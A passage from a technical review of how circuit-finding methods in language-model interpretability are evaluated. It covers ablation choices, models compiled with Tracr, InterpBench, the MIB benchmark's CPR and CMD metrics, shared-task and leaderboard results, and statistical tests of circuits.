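Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit is correct only relative to a particular way of ablating everything else. This objection would apply even if the human researchers had made no mistakes.

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, what values they substituted, whether they treated each token position separately, and whether they destroyed the correct behaviour or restored it. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

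Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit while changing one choice at a time. The original procedure, which ablated nodes with mean values at particular positions, had given 87%. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. When they ablated edges at particular positions, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, the median was well over 100%. Replacing mean values with counterfactual ones lowered the scores, clearly for nodes but not significantly for edges. Ablating at every position also lowered them. The number of sentences used to calculate the mean affected the scores as well.

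The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, so their 87% describes the average over many prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, they found that the circuit matched the model poorly on many of them. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

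Results for other circuits were similar. The Docstring circuit did much better under edge ablation with mean values than with counterfactual ones. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling an athlete's sport shows why the substituted values matter. There are three possible sports, so guessing gives 33% accuracy, and ablating the whole model with mean values gives about the same. With counterfactual values, the ablated parts carry information about another athlete, always one who plays a different sport, so accuracy falls to 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The researchers who described that circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls facts and didn't claim to have found everything needed, so the result doesn't refute them.

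Miller and colleagues don't conclude that any one ablation is right. On IOI, zero ablation removes even the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that still works under it must include the components that work that out. Mean ablation leaves this information in place, so it tests only how the model picks between names. These are different tasks and may well have different circuits, so a method that uses one ablation may not recover a reference circuit found with another, even if both circuits are correct.

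### Models compiled from programs

In GPT-2 small, nobody can tell whether such a disagreement comes from the method, the reference or the ablation. To separate these causes, researchers need a model whose mechanism they know completely. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that builds such models by translating a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. An operation that transforms each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects other positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream, so that one component can write a value there and a later one can read it. It then places the components in layers so that each value is computed before another component reads it.

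One program that researchers often use calculates, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "y x z x w", the first step marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The second step averages the marks up to and including each position, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The compiled model has two layers but uses only the MLP in the first, which does the marking, and the attention head in the second, which does the averaging.

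The head gets the marks from the MLP and each token's position directly from the input, which lets it ignore later tokens. Whether the edge from the input to the head belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the model. Counterfactual ablation swaps in values from another input, but the positions are the same in both inputs, so nothing changes.

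Miller and colleagues used this to explain why ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and head importance scoring all failed to recover the full circuit of this program and of another that reverses a sequence. In the ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues had counted that edge as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but had run the search methods with counterfactual values. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to include only the edges that counterfactual ablation requires, and changed the two older methods to score edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

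Much of the shortfall in the earlier scores came from a mismatched reference circuit rather than from the methods themselves. The same mismatch affects IOI, where Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating nodes with mean values, while ACDC ablates edges with counterfactual values. GPT-2 small, however, has no known program that researchers could read to correct the reference circuit.

A perfect score on these compiled models is weak evidence that a method works elsewhere, partly because three different methods all achieved it. Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, so a method could do well by finding the few parts that aren't. Each variable also has its own dimensions, whereas trained models are thought to store many features in overlapping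 directions (superposition). *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled models lack realism and says that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model this way.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues tried to keep the known circuit but remove the unnatural weights. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to carry out a circuit fixed in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

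Training a new model to give the same outputs as the compiled one would not be enough, because it might calculate them differently. They therefore started from an existing technique, interchange intervention training, which also makes the two models match internally. The experimenter first pairs each part of the compiled model with a part of the new one. Take the MLP that marks the letter x. Training then works like this:

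1. Choose a base input, such as "y x z", and a source input, such as "x y y".
2. Run the compiled model on the base input, but replace the MLP's output with the output it gives on the source input. The marks are now 1, 0, 0 instead of 0, 1, 0, so the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3.
3. Make the same replacement in the paired part of the new model, and train the new model to give the same altered output.

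If the new model did its marking somewhere else, the replacement would have no effect and training would penalize it. But this technique never tests parts of the new model that have no partner, so these can still take part in the calculation. Gupta and colleagues found that in models trained this way, components that were supposed to be outside the circuit often changed the output.

The stricter version also replaces the activations of the unpaired parts and penalizes the model if its output changes. Training continued until each of the 16 main models passed both kinds of test on every validation example. In the finished models, components inside the circuit had large effects on the output, and those outside had almost none.

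That separation holds when the experimenter ablates with counterfactual or mean values. With zero ablation, some components outside the circuit also affect the output, because training only required their contribution to stay constant and the model can still depend on that constant. An InterpBench circuit, like any other, is therefore correct only for certain types of ablation.

Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the new models are more natural than compiled ones. On the letter-counting task, the weights of one MLP had nearly the same distribution as in a model trained in the ordinary way, while the compiled model's weights had a very different one. They also ran ACDC at various thresholds on 11 tasks and ablated everything it rejected. After ablation, the new models' accuracy tracked that of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. Both comparisons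 involve tiny models trained on a single task, so they don't show that the new models resemble GPT-2 small.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five ways of finding circuits on the 16 main models. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which it had not clearly beaten on the circuits found by hand. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. That conclusion is too strong, because 16 models might be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

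EAP's poor result may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every test. EAP multiplies by a gradient, so it gets little signal from such a model. Ordinary language models aren't trained to perfection on one task, so EAP might do better on them.

### Training a locator on known circuits

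With enough known circuits, researchers can train a method on some of them and test it on the others. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) did this with a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as input. For each edge, the network receives the activations from a clean and a corrupted prompt, along with gradients, and predicts whether the edge belongs to the circuit. The network also passes information between edges that feed into one another.

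That exchange is there because edges can depend on one another. If two edges are redundant, a method that scores each edge separately would miss both, while a network that processes them together could in principle learn to detect the redundancy.

Tan and colleagues first had to check that their test circuits were new, and they found that InterpBench was less varied than one would expect from its size. They dropped 48 of the 84 models they considered because these had the same circuits as eight models they kept. They tried to add 30 models from another collection of programs, but only eight passed their checks. They ended up with 16 models for testing and 25 for training, and the training models fell into only seven groups of related cases. No test model closely matched a training model in its program or circuit.

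On the 16 test models, whose circuits were not in its training data, the learned locator had a median AUROC of 0.946. Without the exchange of information between edges, the median fell to 0.926. At least some of what the locator learned therefore carried over to new models, the largest of which had 1,520 edges, compared with 262 in the largest training model.

However, these AUROC values come from circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The smallest sizes make little sense for models this small, since 0.5% of 262 edges is about one edge. When Tan and colleagues used every possible threshold instead, ACDC moved from slightly below the locator to first place. They also counted the correct edges each method found when its circuit could be no larger than the true one. The table gives these results, along with the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit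 size, which measures how well each method's circuits preserve the model's behaviour.

| Method | AUROC, all thresholds (median) | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | Area under faithfulness curve (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Learned locator | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
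| Subnetwork Probing (edges) | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork Probing (nodes) | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

The locator's AUROC in the table comes from a slightly different version of the network, which Tan and colleagues selected for that measure. With circuits of the right size, the locator found less than half of the true edges, and nearly half of the edges it returned were wrong. All the older methods except node-based Subnetwork Probing found more true edges. Once trained, the locator can be quicker to apply to a new model because it needs no search or fitting, but so far it isn't more accurate.

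Because the true circuits are known here, the table also gives direct evidence that a faithful circuit need not be the one the model was built to use. Edge-based Subnetwork Probing preserved the models' behaviour almost as well as ACDC did, yet it found fewer than half of the true edges. EAP found more of the true edges but preserved behaviour much less well.

### From built models to trained ones

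Gupta and colleagues say that InterpBench can serve as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple model won't give faithful results in a large one. This argument is reasonable when a method fails because its search is too crude, but less convincing when it fails because of something peculiar to the built models, such as their tiny gradients.

EAP, for example, did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, but Syed and colleagues found that it recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Either the hand-found circuits are a poor standard for judging methods, or results on built models don't carry over well to trained ones, or both. Tan and colleagues' results narrow the disagreement, since EAP came close to ACDC on most measures of edge recovery in their test models. The choice of test models and scoring rules evidently explains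 some of the disagreement.

A method's success on built models is even weaker evidence of how it will do on trained ones than its failure is. Each built model does one task, while GPT-2 small does many with the same components. Tan and colleagues note that their test models have no normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream in almost every ordinary language model. The simplified IOI circuit in InterpBench leaves out the backup and negative name movers, which methods had the most trouble with in the original. Gupta and colleagues also trained the components outside each circuit to have no effect on the answer. GPT-2 small has no such clean boundary, and some heads that Wang and colleagues included in the IOI circuit contribute only about 1%.

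One could test the link directly by ranking many methods on both built and trained models and checking whether the rankings agree. The correct circuits in trained models aren't known for certain, so the ranking on trained models would have to rely on faithfulness or on circuits found by hand. MIB takes a small step in this direction by including one InterpBench model alongside its trained models. Tan and colleagues ran no tests on ordinary language models and limit their conclusions to built models.

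For now, built models are most useful for finding faults in methods and scoring rules. Miller and colleagues could trace a failure to a single edge because they could read the program. Tan and colleagues could show that a method with a high AUROC may still include many wrong edges because they knew which edges were right. A method that does well on both built models and hand-found circuits has better support than one that does well on only one of them, because the two kinds of answer key tend to be wrong in different ways.

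## Contests between methods on a shared benchmark

Few tasks and models have circuits that were described by hand or built in. To rank methods on the rest, researchers need to run every method on the same prompts and models and score the results by the same rules. Mueller and colleagues designed MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for this and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. It has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method has to find the components and connections that carry out a task. In causal variable localization, it has to find where the model's activations store a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list.

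### What every method runs on

MIB uses four tasks in both tracks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC's school science questions. The circuit track covers twelve task-model pairs, counting addition, subtraction and the two levels of ARC separately. It leaves out pairs in which the model does the task badly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the cutoff as 75% accuracy. Llama is included on IOI with 69%, below this cutoff, but it is always right when only the two names count as possible answers. GPT-2 small appears in only one pair, with IOI.

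Mueller and colleagues wrote corrupted versions of every prompt in advance, so the task is the same for every method. For IOI, the corrupted sentence has a third name in place of the second "John". For arithmetic, both numbers are replaced, and for the multiple-choice tasks, the options are reordered or relabeled.

Researchers can download the training, validation and public test sets, but they can't see the private test set, which decides the official ranking. To enter the circuit track, they upload either an importance score for each edge or nine circuits of specified sizes, and the leaderboard's software evaluates them. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. This prevents a method from doing well by fitting particular prompts, but researchers can still tune a method to the tasks and models, which are the same in both test sets. Some of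 the sets are also small. The colour task, for example, has only 50 private questions.

### CPR and CMD

A method's faithfulness score depends on how large its circuits are, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. They plot faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k and summarize the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

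The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. When a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, with a faithfulness of 1.5 for example, CPR improves but CMD gets worse. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

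They also build different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR they take the edges with the highest scores, which are estimated to help most. For CMD they take the edges with the largest effects in either direction. This is how EAP-IG could score 3.70 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD for the same task, IOI in Gemma-2. A single set of circuits could not have both scores, because an average faithfulness of 3.70 would make its CMD at least 2.70.

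To see what a CMD score means, suppose that a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the edges, and everything at 100%. The distance from 1 is then 1 at every size up to 50%, and 0 at 100%. MIB joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule) and adds up the area:

- From 0.1% to 50% of the edges, the width is 0.499 and the height is 1, so the area is 0.499.
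- From 50% to 100%, the width is 0.5 and the average height is 0.5, so the area is 0.25.

The total is 0.749, which rounds to the 0.75 that Mueller and colleagues report for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method that has found nothing therefore scores about 0.75, not 1. The same circuits have a CPR of 0.25, which also matches the reported figure.

The same arithmetic gives each circuit size's weight in the final score. Mueller and colleagues don't list these weights, but they can be calculated from the ten sizes and the trapezoidal rule.

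| Circuit size (share of edges) | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.75% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The five circuits smaller than 5% together account for 3.4% of the weight, while the circuits of 20% and 50% account for 60%. Yet a researcher could hope to understand only the small circuits. The IOI reference circuit, for example, has only about 3.2% of GPT-2 small's edges. A method could recover nothing at the five smallest sizes, match the model perfectly from 5% upwards, and still have a CMD of 0.034.

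Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object to this weighting and give an example from a subject-verb agreement task in Qwen3-1.7B. One set of circuits recovers the behaviour from the smallest sizes on, while a second recovers nothing until about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The second set scores better on both of MIB's metrics, with a CPR of 1.01 against 0.94 and a CMD of 0.05 against 0.06. They propose a score that averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1% to 2% counts as much as the step from 10% to 20%. It also gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. The first set scores 0.76 on this measure and the second 0.59.

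### The circuit results

The table shows the CMD scores of several methods on four of the task-model pairs. The last column gives the AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others, on a small model with a known IOI circuit. Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench technique to train this circuit into the model, which has six layers and four heads per layer.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | ARC (hard), Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
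|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
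| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues tested two versions of EAP-IG. The usual one blends the prompts, and the other blends the activations one layer at a time, which takes more model runs. They conclude that the usual version does best on average across both metrics, though EAP, UGS and the version that blends activations remain competitive.

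IOI no longer separates the leading methods on GPT-2 small, where plain EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and the learned mask all score 0.03. On Qwen-2.5, plain EAP scores 0.16, while the other three score 0.03 or less. A researcher who tested only on GPT-2 small would have concluded that integrated gradients add nothing. On the hard ARC questions, however, plain EAP beats both versions of EAP-IG.

EAP scores better with counterfactual values (0.03) than with mean values (0.28) partly because MIB tests every circuit by replacing the edges outside it with counterfactual values. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favors a search that used the same values. On the model with a known circuit, where the correct answer doesn't come from an ablation score, mean values do slightly better (0.78 against 0.73).

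Exact edge patching, which measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, has the most surprising results. It has the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its score of 0.49 is closer to that of random circuits than to that of EAP-IG. On the model with a known circuit, it does worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it does poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone and so can miss interactions between edges. They add, though, that UGS trains all its edges together and isn't the best method either.

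Neither reason fully accounts for the AUROC of 0.28. Noise from too few examples should push the score towards the 0.5 of a random order, not well below it. A score of 0.28 means the method usually ranked a true edge below a false one. Interactions between edges could cause this, but Mueller and colleagues don't test that. The random circuits' average of 0.44, from three seeds, also shows that scores on this one small model vary by chance. Still, the column is a reason for caution about the others, because EAP-IG with blended inputs, the overall winner, ranks the true edges less well than plain EAP does.

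Methods that select whole components do badly partly because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size. In GPT-2 small, an attention head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, 1.3% of the model's total, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges can't contain one. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran node attribution patching on single neurons, each of which counts as a small fraction of its component. The method's poor scores are weak evidence that it picks the wrong components.

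Information flow routes rate an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without patching. They usually beat random circuits, but not on the hard ARC questions, and on IOI in Llama they scored 0.84 while random circuits scored 0.74.

### Finding a concept in the activations

For the second track, Mueller and colleagues first write down a hypothesis about how a model does the task, as a series of steps with named variables. For multiple choice, they suppose that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. A method must find features of the model's activations that correspond to one of these variables. The test swaps those features between two runs:

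1. The base prompt says that salmon meat is pink, and its fourth option, D, is "pink".
2. The counterfactual prompt labels the options E, Z, F and L, and "pink" is the third, so the answer is F.
3. The experimenter runs the model on the base prompt, but sets the chosen features to the values they take on the counterfactual prompt.

The model should now output C, the third letter in the base prompt, if the features encode the position, and F if they encode the answer itself. The score is the percentage of such swaps in which the model outputs the predicted answer.

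The methods differ in which features they can swap. The simplest swaps the whole activation vector at one token and layer. Three others divide the vector into neurons (here, its individual dimensions), principal components or SAE features, and train a mask to select some of them. The SAEs come from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the vector, training them so that swapping along them gives the answers predicted by the hypothesis. It is the only one of these methods that uses the hypothesis to construct features rather than just select them.

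The table gives results for multiple choice. The first number is the average over all layers, and the number in brackets is the best layer.

| Features swapped | Answer, Gemma-2 | Position, Gemma-2 | Answer, Llama-3.1 | Position, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 95 (100) | 79 (96) | 90 (99) | 78 (93) |
| Selected neurons | 89 (100) | 56 (76) | 85 (98) | 57 (66) |
| Selected SAE features | 76 (89) | 48 (57) | 74 (99) | 56 (66) |
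| Selected principal components | 63 (79) | 55 (74) | 49 (60) | 65 (76) |
| The whole vector | 62 (100) | 43 (69) | 74 (100) | 49 (69) |

DAS does best on most variables, but its 100% for the answer variable in Gemma-2 proves little, because swapping the whole vector also reaches 100% at its best layer. Late in the model, the vector at the last token largely determines the answer, so swapping it replaces the answer without isolating the variable. On the easy ARC questions in Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector even beats DAS at the best layer, by 100% to 94%. A best-layer score is therefore informative only when compared with the whole-vector score. For the position variable in Gemma-2, DAS does much better, with 96% against 69% for the whole vector. In Qwen-2.5 the scores are 96% and 95%, so the best-layer score for DAS is almost uninformative.

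SAE features did no better than plain neurons overall, and often did clearly worse. The one small exception among the averages came from RAVEL, an additional task in this track that asks methods to separate a city's country, continent and language. For continent in Gemma-2, SAE features scored 64% and neurons 63%. The overall result matters because researchers train SAEs to provide better units of analysis than neurons. However, the track uses variables chosen in advance, so it doesn't test whether SAEs help researchers discover concepts they hadn't thought of. SAEs also had a handicap that neurons don't, because an SAE fails to reproduce part of each vector. The experimenters left that part at its base value, so any information in it wasn't swapped.

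A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. For addition, Mueller and colleagues hypothesized that the model stores whether to carry a one. In Gemma-2, DAS averaged 31% and the whole vector 30%, which they describe as chance level. In Llama-3.1, the figures were 52% and 35%. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

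### The 2025 shared task

The organizers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that four teams submitted ten methods, eight for finding circuits and two for finding concepts.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing circuit methods. One approach averages the edge scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Another starts training a mask from EAP-IG's scores, so the mask needs less training. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

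A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, noticed that an edge can have a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative one on another. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign wasn't consistent. They also set the share of the circuit that had to be helpful edges, and chose the edges by solving an optimization problem instead of adding them one at a time. Their CMD scores mostly matched or slightly beat those of the best baselines, but they did worse on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

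Many of the gains are too small to trust. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the averaging method and the method from Nikankin's team both had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. But Mueller and colleagues had earlier reported 0.02 for EAP-IG on the private set, so the baseline's reported scores differ by as much as the improvement. The reported scores differ much more on the hard ARC questions. For EAP-IG on the private set, Mueller and colleagues give a CPR of 0.31, while Arad and colleagues give 0.98, which is also the original figure for the public set. One of the tables probably contains a mistake.

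The comparison is also incomplete. Arad and colleagues' CMD table has 55 cells for the five listed entries, one for each entry on each task-model pair (with addition and subtraction averaged), and 34 are empty. The ensembles have results for three pairs, none with a model larger than Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Arad and colleagues say there is no clear winner because the best method depends on the metric. They point out that missing results don't necessarily mean a method needs too much compute, since a team may have lacked access to GPUs before the deadline. They didn't compare running times.

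In the concept track, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the average score for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%, and the scores for the other two attributes rose about 9 points each. Scores on the carry variable did not improve. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. It is mildly reassuring that the simpler of the team's two extensions did about as well as the more flexible one, but Arad and colleagues still ask for further controls.

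### The leaderboard in 2026

MIB's leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and Matryoshka Attribution took the lead in 2026. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives each edge a score and trains all the scores together. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, keeps the highest-scoring edges up to that size, and replaces the rest with counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Because the size changes at every step, one training run gives a ranking from which researchers can take circuits of any size.

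This lead is very large, but it is unclear what it means. Circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1.0. Both leading entries are above that, so the whole difference between them comes from circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves describe this as a flaw of CPR, as well as the small weight it gives to small circuits. They propose an additional measure, compactness, based on how often the circuit scores the right answer above the counterfactual one. Compactness can't exceed 100%, and it averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. MIB's leaderboard already has a partial remedy, a column that maps each result into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, so that no single task can dominate.

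Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, this time with whole components and on the public test set, and compared them with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution won on CPR, mostly by overshooting, but JuntaLearner won on CMD. Summed over the twelve task-model pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, which gives average CMD scores of about 0.24 and 0.92. The random circuits in MIB's original table score between 0.68 and 0.75. Those circuits are made of edges, so the comparison is loose, but by this measure Matryoshka Attribution's circuits resemble the full model very poorly.

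The leader still seems to be good at finding small sets of components that produce the right answer. In the same comparison, it reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner, and it won on the logarithmic score, which gives no credit for overshooting. Arora and colleagues trained it to raise the logit difference, which CPR measures, and CMD penalizes that increase. Its CPR is therefore not a good reason to choose it when the goal is a circuit that behaves like the model.

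Scores that researchers calculate themselves may not match the leaderboard even when they use MIB's prompts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a CPR of 0.97 for both EAP and EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, whereas Mueller and colleagues reported 1.20 and 2.01. Its CMD scores, 0.03 for both methods, agree with theirs. The CPR scores probably differ because *Circuit Fingerprints* calculated both metrics from the same circuits, chosen by the size of each edge's effect. CPR and CMD then add up to 1, as they must if faithfulness never exceeds 1. Comparing a new method's CPR with a published one is therefore risky unless both were calculated in the same way.

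Other researchers use MIB to test one part of a method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in MIB's attribution methods with RelP, which changes the rules for the backward pass, and compares CMD scores on Llama-3.1. Because the rest of the method stays the same, a change in the score can be attributed to RelP.

### Comparing methods on a new task

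MIB ranks methods only on its own tasks, and the ranking may not hold on others. CircuitKIT, a library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, makes this easier to check. It runs its thirteen circuit-finding methods through one interface and stores their results in one format, so a user can change the method without rewriting the rest of the experiment. It also calculates six diagnostics for each circuit and includes matched baselines.

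Most of these methods need corrupted prompts, and writing them is often the hardest part of a new task. CircuitKIT can generate them from a user's own data with a template. For data that has no natural corrupted version, it offers two methods that need only clean prompts: the mask method IBCircuit and contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

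Seth and colleagues divide the methods by how well they have been tested. Six are "stable", meaning they have run on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The other seven, including CircuitKIT's version of exact edge patching, have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2 small. MIB's results show why that isn't enough, since exact edge patching does very well on IOI in GPT-2 small but poorly on the next model.

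A toolkit also lacks some of a benchmark's protections. It has no private test set, and users choose their own prompts and settings, so two groups can get different rankings without either making a mistake. MIB gives comparable results on a few fixed tasks, while CircuitKIT gives results on the task a researcher cares about, but other researchers may not be able to compare those results with their own.

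### What a high score leaves open

Comparing methods on a shared benchmark assumes that its score ranks better circuits higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests this assumption by scoring two circuits of the same size, one known to be better, and checking whether the score ranks the worse one higher. No search is involved, so a wrong ranking must be due to the score.

Both CPR and CMD depend on faithfulness, which can be perfect even for an incomplete circuit. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that MIB can't measure completeness in ordinary models, where nobody knows the full set of relevant components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues address part of the problem by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Their measure, which they call kill, is

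kill = (m(full) − m(full without the circuit)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Suppose the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores −1. If the model still scores 3 without the circuit, kill is (4 − 3) / 5 = 0.2, and components outside the circuit still produce most of the behaviour. If it scores 0, kill is 0.8.

A high kill score can also be misleading, because removing components that the model uses for every task would disrupt any task. A second measure, net, therefore subtracts from the kill score the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. If a circuit has a kill score of 0.8 and removing it causes average damage of 0.7 on other tasks, its net score is 0.1.

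Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied these measures to attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks per model. The table gives averages over the fifteen model-task pairs, on their logarithmic scale. All the methods except JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution rank heads by signed scores, so the heads that help the task most come first.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
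|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG, the best method in MIB's original comparison, ranks last of these five methods on every measure, though the tasks, units and weighting of sizes all differ from MIB's. In Qwen3, its circuits matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but their net score was negative on three tasks, meaning that removing them damaged the other tasks more than the one they were supposed to explain. The same heads repeatedly ranked at the top for different tasks. A faithfulness score can't detect this because it only tests what the circuit does when the rest of the model is ablated.

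Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who report these results, developed JuntaLearner and designed the new measures. They trained JuntaLearner by patching the circuit itself, which is also how kill is measured, while Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, which is how faithfulness is measured. They acknowledge that this difference helps explain why JuntaLearner leads on kill and Matryoshka Attribution does relatively better on faithfulness.

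## Tests against random circuits and resampled data

A benchmark ranks methods, but a researcher who has found a circuit in a model also needs to know how far to trust it. Comparing the circuit with random parts of the same model shows whether it performs better than chance. Repeating the search on a new sample of prompts shows whether the method would find it again. A circuit can pass the first check but fail the second, because a method could return a different circuit each time, all of them far better than random ones.

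### Three strict tests

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but had no rule for when a discrepancy was too large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim they rejected only if the data would have had less than a 5% probability if it were true.

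The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt and counts how often the circuit's is higher. If the two were interchangeable, this would happen about half the time, so the null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. A circuit passes if the data don't reject this hypothesis. The test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

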